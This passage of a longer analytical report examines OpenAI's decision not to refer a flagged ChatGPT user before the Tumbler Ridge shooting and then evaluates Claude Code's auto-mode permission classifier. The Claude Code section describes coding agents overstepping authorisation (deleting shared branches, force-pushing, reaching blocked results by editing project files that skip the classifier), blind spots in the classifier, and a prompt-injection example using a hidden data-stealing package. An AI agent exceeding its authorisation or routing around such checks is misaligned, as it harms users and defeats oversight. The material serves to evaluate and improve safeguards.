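The biological and cyber monitors mainly control whether a user sees an answer. Blocking an answer does less against someone who is planning a shooting, because that person may not need any information from the model. OpenAI can also ban the account, but a ban doesn't stop the user from carrying out the plan. The most serious decision in these cases is therefore whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to tell the police about a user who killed eight people the following February.

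### From the flag to the attack

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that scans for misuse, including the furthering of violence, detected the account in June 2025. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that one of the later lawsuits gives the reason for the flag as "gun violence activity and planning". People at OpenAI read the conversations, and the company banned the account.

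On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after it learned of the attack.

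Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence. She disclosed that the shooter had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI had found only after the shooter's name became public.

The conversations are still secret, so nobody outside OpenAI and the police can judge how strong the warning was. The Next Web (2026) describes them as scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI gave them to the RCMP after the shooting, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused when provincial officials asked to see them, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

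### Which decisions failed

OpenAI made four separate decisions about this user, and they did not all go wrong.

| Decision | Who or what made it | Result | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this account need a closer look? | Automated screen | Flagged | No |
| Did the user break OpenAI's rules? | People | Account banned | No |
| Should the police know? | People | Not referred | Not by the old criterion, OpenAI says; yes by the new one |
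| Has a banned user come back? | System for detecting repeat violators | Second account missed | Yes |

Software flagged the first account on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and people reviewed it eight months before the attack. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed what happened next, because the case had already reached the people responsible for deciding it.

OpenAI could have caught the second account in two ways. Its system for finding banned users who return could have recognised the shooter, or its content screen could have flagged the new conversations regardless of who wrote them. Bond reports that the shooter went on talking to ChatGPT through the second account and that OpenAI was unaware of it until after the attack. The system for finding returning users clearly failed. Whether the content screen also failed depends on the conversations, because if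 they were harmless, it had nothing to flag.

According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province says OpenAI held a name, an email address, IP addresses and a rough location for both of the user's accounts. That doesn't prove the accounts were easy to link, since a returning user can give a new email address and many people can share an IP address. The families make a more damaging allegation in their lawsuit, that OpenAI tells people whose accounts it has shut down how to resume using the service, with tips for getting round a 30-day suspension, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

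The last two decisions in the table also affected each other. Once OpenAI bans someone, it sees nothing more of that person unless it detects their next account. Missing the second account would have mattered less if OpenAI had called the police in June, and staff who found that account could have reconsidered the referral with more evidence, including the user's return. OpenAI was relying on its detection of repeat violators when it banned the user without a referral, and O'Leary gave no estimate of how often that detection fails.

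### The old criterion and the new one

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if reviewers found what O'Leary calls "credible and imminent planning". According to The Decoder, a company spokeswoman described the test to the Wall Street Journal slightly differently, as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI says this account did not meet the test on the evidence it had.

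The new criterion lets reviewers conclude that violence may be imminent even if a user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if the company discovered it today.

Suppose a user spends several evenings describing a school shooting, with anger and in growing detail, but never names the school, gives a date or mentions owning a gun. A reviewer looking for a plan will find little evidence of one. Under the new criterion, the reviewer can treat the anger and repetition as signs of danger. But a novelist or a frightened student with no intention of hurting anyone might write something similar, so the looser rule will flag more of these users as well as more people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

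OpenAI's threshold for notifying the police has changed less than the evidence that counts towards it. In April 2026, OpenAI still said that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk". But reviewers now have to infer imminence from someone's state of mind, where before they could look for a date or a weapon. That takes more judgment, so two careful reviewers are more likely to disagree.

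Whether OpenAI would refer the June account today is hard to test, because anyone who reads those conversations now knows what followed. A fairer test would be to remove identifying details from the conversations, mix them with a few hundred other flagged cases, and give the whole set to reviewers who hadn't seen them before. This would also show how many of the other cases reviewers would refer to the police under the new rule. If they referred the account and three others, the rule would look like a clear improvement, but if they referred it and 150 others, the rule's value would depend on how much harm those referrals did.

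OpenAI may also have changed its criterion early enough to refer the account before the attack. O'Leary dated the company's work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned but not referred under the old rule. If the new rule was in force by early February, reviewing those accounts might have turned up this one. That would have been a small job compared with screening new traffic, since OpenAI had already found the accounts and judged that they broke its rules.

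### Who decided not to call the police

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the conversations and that some had urged managers to contact the Canadian police. In The Next Web's account of that report, those employees saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm, but the company's leaders applied a "higher threshold" and decided the case did not meet it. O'Leary's letter describes human review but does not mention any disagreement.

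In lawsuits filed in September 2026, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. One complaint claims that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or someone under him made the decision, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but can't yet prove it.

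OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, and that political and public relations considerations play no role. In the statement as Bond quotes it, Kwon does not say whether some investigators recommended a referral.

The two accounts require different remedies. If OpenAI is right, its criterion was too strict, and it has already changed it. If the plaintiffs are right, trained reviewers recognised the danger and someone with other priorities overruled them. A looser criterion would not reliably fix that, because the same people could overrule the next recommendation. The company would also have to change who has the final say, for instance by letting its threat assessors contact the police without approval from outside their team.

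Even in the mildest version of events, the people who reviewed the case disagreed about whether it was serious enough to report to the police. OpenAI could treat such disagreement as a reason to seek another opinion. It now sends cases with signs of serious harm to a more detailed investigation with structured criteria, which may provide one.

### How long cases wait

Delay did not cause the failure in this case, since OpenAI reviewed the account and banned it in the same month, but delay could cause failures in other cases. In November 2026 the Observer published a former employee's claim that the review backlog ran to months and that reviewers read one case only after the date planned for the violence had passed. The claim comes from one person and is unconfirmed. OpenAI described its review process in April but did not say how many reviewers it has or how long flagged cases wait, so its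 description neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

A delay of months would matter much more here than in most moderation. A reviewer who takes down a hateful post late still spares later readers, but one who reads a threat after the planned date of an attack cannot help to prevent the attack, even if the screen and the reviewer both judged the threat correctly. If reviewers would recognise 90% of the real threats in their queue but read only half of them in time, they can help to prevent at most 45% of the attacks.

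Moving urgent cases to the front of the queue would help if software can tell which ones are urgent. This is easiest when a user gives a date, and much harder in the cases the new criterion is meant to cover, where the user never mentions timing. OpenAI could show how quickly it reviews flagged threats by publishing the median wait and the wait for the slowest 5%.

### The lawsuits

Seven families of people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. Both groups accuse the defendants of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

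British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in the same city on 21 September. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product. They want the company to change ChatGPT and to pay costs that include the emergency response and a new school. The province also complains that OpenAI, in its written guidelines for its models, instructed ChatGPT to assume that users had good intentions. That complaint concerns what the model said to the shooter, so it could succeed or fail regardless of how a court judges the decision about the police.

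OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the earlier suits. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported dozens of such motions on 18 September. The company argues that courts in British Columbia should hear the claims. Gulf News notes that damages there would probably be much lower. Sharma responds that OpenAI made its decision in California. Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, reported that on 9 November the province was still arguing that its case should stay in the United States, because the chat logs and the company's internal review records are there.

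Those records could settle much of what is now in dispute, including what the user wrote, what the reviewers recommended and who rejected their recommendations. The argument over location therefore affects both how much the public will learn and how much OpenAI might have to pay.

The lawsuits may also change how AI companies weigh missed threats against false alarms. In ordinary moderation, false alarms are easier to see than misses, but referrals to the police can reverse this. If a company fails to report someone who then kills people, the failure may become widely known. A harmless person who is reported may never learn who called the police and has good reason to keep quiet about the visit. A company that responds mainly to lawsuits and headlines will probably refer too many people, while one that responds mainly to user complaints may refer too few.

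### Prevention, privacy and the police

British Columbia claims in its suit that a single call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but nobody can know. According to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*, the police had earlier taken firearms from the shooter over mental health concerns, and she had been hospitalized under the province's mental health law. The weapons used in the attack included an untraced gun. If this is accurate, the police already knew that she might be dangerous, and their earlier action had not been enough.

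The same history also supports referring the account to the police. OpenAI's reviewers had only what the user had typed, whereas the police could have connected it with the seized guns and the time in hospital. A report that looked borderline to OpenAI might therefore have looked urgent to a local officer. A referral in effect defers the decision again, this time to someone with much more context. Requiring OpenAI to establish a credible and imminent plan by itself made poor use of what the police knew.

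In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the victims, asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting or only the risk of reporting too much. It's a fair question, though over-reporting is a real risk too.

Part of that risk is the loss of privacy. People tell ChatGPT about violent thoughts for many reasons, including fear, anger, writing fiction and wanting help. If they expect such conversations to bring the police, they may stop talking, and the company would lose the warning sign and the chance to calm them down. Many users did not know that OpenAI forwards some conversations to human readers. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported it as a revelation when the company mentioned it in a blog post on a teenager's suicide.

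British Columbia replies that privacy did not prevent a referral in this case, because the policy in force in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. That answers the legal objection, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI should make referrals, since a policy can allow a referral without requiring one.

A wrongful referral can do serious harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over his messages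 without ChatGPT's replies.

Nobody outside the investigation can say whether this referral prevented harm to a child or led to a harmless man being jailed. The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies is reasonable either way. A sentence that looks like a plan on its own may be an answer to the model's question, or part of a story the user and the model were writing together. If OpenAI's reviewers need the surrounding conversation to judge a threat, as the company says, the police need it too.

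The other main objection is the workload for the police. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". OpenAI's recent rate under the looser criterion is lower than that, at a little over 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year. But the allegation could still be true, because the number of similar accounts that OpenAI decides not to refer is unknown.

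A looser rule can quickly add to the work. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts for violent content in a year and ten of their owners would go on to attack someone.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 100 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 | 8 |
| Future attackers not referred | 6 | 2 |
| Referrals per future attacker | 25 | 125 |

The looser rule identifies four more attackers but produces 900 more referrals, or 225 for each additional attacker. If the police stop half of the attackers referred to them, each additional attack prevented takes 450 referrals. That may be well worth it if a typical referral leads to a check of police records and a conversation, but a referral that leads to armed officers at the door or weeks in a cell does far more harm to someone wrongly referred. The right threshold for OpenAI therefore depends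 partly on how the police in each country respond.

OpenAI can also take milder steps on weaker evidence. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times. Software can reasonably pause an account without human review because a mistaken pause does much less damage than a mistaken arrest, although a pause also does much less to stop someone determined to attack.

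Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the company should not set the threshold. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them, and he favours a legal duty to report violent threats. American law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, but someone reviewing a violent conversation usually has to predict what the user will do. A law that punished companies for every missed threat could lead them to report almost anything violent, so a workable duty would have to define a threat narrowly or protect companies that made a reasonable judgment.

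### What 200 referrals can show

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

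The same total could come from a very good system or a very bad one. Both columns below are invented.

| | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Real threats among them | 150 | 10 |
| Harmless people referred | 50 | 190 |
| Real threats not referred | 10 | 190 |
| Precision | 75% | 5% |
| Recall | 94% | 5% |

OpenAI cannot calculate precision or recall from the number of referrals alone. For precision, it would also need to know what became of the people it referred, and for recall, it would need an estimate of the real threats it did not refer. A change in the number would be just as hard to interpret, because a rise to 400 could mean that more people were using ChatGPT, that reviewers had become less strict, or that more users were planning violence.

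OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Brazilian case probably isn't among the 200. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the arrest was around 20 June, and OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began. (Anthropic has reportedly referred a user in Florida to the police as well, but a single case can't show how often a company is right.)

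Even complete records of what happened after each referral would leave some doubt. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. An arrest doesn't prove that the person would have carried out the plan. OpenAI could still report how often the police found a weapon or other signs of preparation, how often prosecutors brought charges, and how often officers closed the case after a conversation. If the police closed 190 of 200 cases that way, the criterion for referral would probably be too loose.

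Outside experts could look for misses by reading a random sample of the accounts that OpenAI investigated but did not refer. Like OpenAI's own reviewers, they would have only the text to judge from, so they might make some of the same mistakes. When the police name someone who has carried out or attempted a serious attack, OpenAI could also check whether that person had an account, whether the screen flagged it, and what the reviewers decided. It found the second Tumbler Ridge account this way. If it did this routinely and published the totals, outsiders could see what share of the known attackers who had discussed violence with ChatGPT had been reported by OpenAI beforehand. The estimate would be rough because attacks are rare, and people who gave false details would be hard to match to their accounts.

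OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular metric.

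## Claude Code: a classifier in place of the human approver

OpenAI's staff decide a small number of very serious cases, whereas people who use coding agents may approve dozens or hundreds of small actions a day while trying to get other work done. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and at first it asked for permission before most actions. Users accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Some avoided the requests by switching off every check.

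In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In this mode the user, previously the main check on a bad command, is the fallback. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Newer versions start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, unless a setting overrides it, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

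### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets through, without checking, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions the user has specifically allowed in advance. It also lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control, software that records changes to a project. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

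The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows will run. When it flags one, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before giving a final answer.

At both stages the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve something. It removed the outputs because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier everything, which made it worse at catching unauthorised actions.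 When the classifier saw only the commands, it missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead.

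Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, so a session of 500 actions would have about two false blocks. Stopping for each one would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. If the errors were unrelated, three false blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions. So a run of three probably means that the agent keeps trying the same thing or that the classifier keeps misclassifying the same request, and the user can resolve either problem. The rule counts only blocks, so a dangerous action that the classifier allows does not help bring the user back in.

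### The March tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch. The first contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project), and it began deleting the copies on a shared server. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data to outsiders.

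| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flags, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. The filter flagged about 850 of the 10,000 real actions, and the second stage cleared about 810 of those, or 95%. The second stage also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter flagged.

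Most users would probably accept that trade-off. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the filter alone would block about 91 harmless actions for every dangerous one it caught, and both stages together would block about five.

The 17% figure is very uncertain because it corresponds to nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) Each of the 52 cases was an action that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged. The set could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed, just as the scan's count of missed cancers could not include those in patients who never had a biopsy.

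In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified what was dangerous about the action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new action.

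This may also explain why the second stage clears some dangerous actions. To recognise a false alarm, it often has to find evidence that the user wanted the action, and sometimes it accepts weak evidence. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approved each action.

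### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Few people seem to approve actions that carefully. For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

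The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
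| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so they were a particularly weak fallback. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The shortfall is unlikely to be chance if the cases were independent. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if the misses came from only a few of them, the 5% is much less certain. A likely explanation for the shortfall is that some commands look less dangerous than others to both people and the classifier.

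These numbers also show how much depends on the way a company combines the two checks.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Tester alone | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 89.0% |
| Both check everything, and either can block | 89.6% |
| Classifier flags, and the tester decides | 13.0% |

Asking a person to check everything as well would have added less than one percentage point. Sending each flagged command to a person to decide would have lost most of the benefit, because the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. This usually happens when a weak check comes last in a series. Real users in that position would probably do better than the testers, since they would see far fewer requests and each would come with a reason for concern. Still, the result supports Anthropic's decision to have the classifier block an action instead of asking the user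 about it.

The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. In modeling coding agents, Turan assumed a similar decline, but also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Here, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before fatigue had much time to build up, so shorter sessions or more breaks would solve only a small part of the problem.

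Even the decline might not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

In the earlier example of Chow's rule, sending an item to a reviewer was never worthwhile if the reviewer caught fewer than 21% of harmful items. The testers were well below that threshold, catching only one dangerous command in seven. The threshold would change with different penalties, but interrupting a reviewer who misses that many is rarely worthwhile.

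### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and it benefits if people accept auto mode. It reports that auto-mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design choices to explain, but the setting may have made people look worse than they are. Testers lose nothing if a command deletes someone else's practice project, so they may be less careful than a developer would be with a database that customers use. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more attentive than usual.

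The study also measured only misses, so a tester or classifier that refused every request would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figure for how often either refused harmless commands in this environment, although the classifier's false-alarm rate in the March test was low.

The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch. Its typical miss in March was an action that grew out of the user's request and seemed to have the user's consent. A dangerous command inserted from outside usually has no such connection to the task, so the classifier should be less likely to allow it. The 89% catch rate is close to the 83% for the 52 overeager actions, which suggests that any advantage was small, but with only 52 cases it is hard to be sure.

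Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review on how much harm each one involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live service's production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

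This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but it can't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would then look safer per flagged session but slightly worse overall. Anthropic does not give the share of each kind that was flagged. Users also chose auto mode for themselves at that time, and those who did may have had different habits or easier tasks. The figures leave out any harm that the safety system missed, and they rely on the grading model's judgment of what users had asked for.

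"Manual approval" didn't always mean that someone read the request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw. The comparison is a reasonable test of manual mode as people use it, but not of what careful review could achieve.

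### Approval habits outside Anthropic

In an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) also found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who read code carefully were therefore not reliably more careful about commands, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

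Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers don't claim that awareness causes carelessness, and the participants were volunteers describing their own habits. But the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about dangerous commands would make them read the requests.

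Part of the problem is that a request may not show what a command will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31 the request had shown a command but not its effect on the files (some reports involved both). Because the researchers started from reports of problems, these numbers don't show how often approval works.

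### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier has a similar difficulty, and independent tests that concentrated on it found much higher miss rates than Anthropic did. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on deployed software. Each request had a clear purpose but left something important open, such as which servers it covered or how much damage a mistake could do. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

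| | Result |
|---|---|
| All unauthorised actions that auto mode let through | 81.0% |
| Unauthorised actions let through among the 160 actions the classifier checked | 70.3% |
| Acceptable actions blocked among those 160 | 31.9% |
| Actions that skipped the classifier as edits inside the project | 36.8% |

Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict the 17% from March, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The test mostly required the classifier to decide how much a user had agreed to, which Anthropic had already identified as the classifier's main weakness. The results are weak evidence about the miss rate in ordinary work, where many requests are clearer.

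The last row of the table shows a gap in what the classifier checks. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. The published rates imply that about 36% of the unauthorised actions took this route, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them. Anthropic allows these edits because the developer can review them later, but that doesn't help if an edit changes a running system before anyone looks at it. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, when the agent was cleaning up old files.

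Even a command that reaches the classifier may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common instruction to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file called the Makefile. In one project it removes only files that the computer can easily recreate, while in another it removes the source code and its history. Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to consider a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text appears among the agent's commands. But the classifier never sees the contents of a harmful script that was already in the project, even if the agent has read them.

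The researchers built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to allow it. A model reads a short report of the files the command changed, the passwords it read and the connections it attempted. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The researchers tested Caper and auto mode on 682 tasks with various hazards, and on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files.

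| Share of tasks that ended in harm | Various hazards | Harm hidden in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper, running inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Auto mode did little better than no approval on the hidden harms. The difference is nine tasks out of 102, which could be chance, and the agent without approval ran in different software. The comparison with Caper is fairer because both ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and the same model making the decisions. In that comparison, knowing the command's effects prevented most of the harm.

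A stricter classifier would not have achieved this. For each of the 102 dangerous tasks, the researchers made a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Their own approver blocked 61.8% of the safe versions without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. Even an alert person who saw only the command would have had the same trouble telling the two versions apart.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to make the decisions in both systems, so the results test auto mode's design more than the version Anthropic ships. They also built the hidden-harm test themselves, and neither test included an attacker who knew how Caper worked. Such an attacker could write a tool that behaves well in the isolated copy and causes harm later.

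Anthropic has improved the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it. Its input now shows whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that might discard it, and whether a destination is public before the agent sends code there. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks before and after these and other changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so neither figure is the miss rate in real use.

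The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 such attacks succeeded in a commissioned test, but he wants more independent confirmation. In his example, a software package contains an instruction for the agent to download files with a second package before running the tests. The second package secretly steals data, but the instruction looks like normal setup work and the classifier hasn't read the second package's code.

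### Where to keep a person

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The low rate for single actions doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of those actions are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The higher rate for plans shows that many users consider a plan closely enough to disagree with it, but not that they are good at spotting danger, since they may reject a plan for being slow or for misunderstanding the task.

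One reason may be that plans give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how different agents ask for approval and finds that the most informative requests show a plan or a diff, which is a record of exactly what an edit changes. Requests to approve a single command are the most common kind in commercial products and usually show only the command. Similarly, in the developers' survey, people who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. A plan also comes up only once per task, so reading it takes much less time than reading every command. But it can't show actions the agent decides on later, so a user who approves a plan still needs some check on the commands that follow.

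Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the actions involve high-stakes changes to production systems. Its documentation also suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users can follow this advice without giving up auto mode entirely. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the software applies a user's "ask" rules before it consults the classifier. A team could require a person's approval for every command that changes its production database and leave the rest to auto mode. This would also catch some of the classifier's misses, because the approval request would appear whether or not the classifier would have classified the command as dangerous.

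The testers' results suggest that such a rule will work only if requests are rare and the person has enough information to decide. To judge a database migration, which changes how a database is organised, the person would need to read the script and check that a backup exists. In one of Wu, Chen and colleagues' tasks, the command "make migrate" also deleted three tables, which a reviewer could not have known from the command alone.

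Companies may also need to rewrite their own rules. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at Playtika, as saying that the AI is now the approver but most governance documents still name a human. If a company requires a person to approve each production change, auto mode won't meet that requirement until someone adds the ask rule.

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. When it launched auto mode, Anthropic similarly recommended running Claude Code in an isolated environment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. An agent that has no password for the production database can't delete it, even if the classifier and the user both approve the command. But useful work often needs some of that access. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious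 to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and says that any task that needs the network weakens the isolation.

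## No failures observed: OpenAI's agent monitor and the GPT-6 Astra tests

Claude Code's classifier judges each action before it runs. OpenAI also checks its own coding agents after they have finished, and in some of its most reassuring results, those checks found nothing.

### A monitor for OpenAI's own coding agents

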